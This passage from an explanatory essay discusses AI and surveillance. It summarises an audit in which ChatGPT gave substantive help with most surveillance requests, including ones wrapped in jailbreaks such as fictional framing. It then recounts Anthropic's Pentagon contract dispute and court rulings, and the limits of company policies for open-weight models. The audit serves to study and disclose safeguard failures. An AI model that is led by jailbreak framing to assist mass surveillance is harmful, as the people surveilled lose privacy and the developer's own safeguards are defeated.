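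A written policy doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested 110 surveillance-related requests on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language and half used jailbreaks, which are tricks, such as fictional framing, for getting around a model's safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 73 of the 110 overall. When Hussain added a standard jailbreak to the start of the 22 unsuccessful plain requests, 8 of them succeeded.

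The audit shows that a user without special skills could get past OpenAI's safeguards, often just by asking. But these rates don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT, and some could have come from an engineer with an ordinary job, since hotels and airports also need camera systems. One person judged all the answers, although two language models mostly agreed with those judgements. The audit also didn't compare ChatGPT's help with what a web search would find.

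Hussain recommends that AI companies disclose which model version answers the public and support regular outside audits, and that governments consider making them publish risk assessments. Stricter refusals would also have a drawback, because a model that refused every question about sentiment or cameras would be of little use to health researchers or to journalists investigating surveillance.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

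A company's own government can also pressure it to drop a limit. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that mass domestic surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with the company.

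In March, the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasons. Officials pointed out that Anthropic could alter the model and its safeguards. They also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made them doubt that the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no way to switch the model off remotely.

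Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon was still free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on AI safety.

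The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, also calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

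Supporters of the Pentagon can reasonably say that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon can choose another supplier, which makes a company's refusal a weak protection for the public. Hussain notes that OpenAI's own agreement with the department also rules out mass domestic surveillance, through contract terms and by keeping the models in the cloud. A later contract could drop those terms without a vote in Congress.

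It is also unclear whether a daily map of Americans' anger, with no names on it, would count as mass surveillance under either company's terms. Anthropic's restriction covers only Americans, and Amodei says the company supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so it might not object to a map of another country.

Company policies do little about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can attach conditions to the download, but it can't see what people do with the model on their own computers or cut off their access. The monitoring tool that OpenAI discovered mostly used such a model. Developers could keep future models private, but they can't recall the copies that people already have. A law on what police may do with people's posts would still apply to a police force that ran an open-weight model itself.
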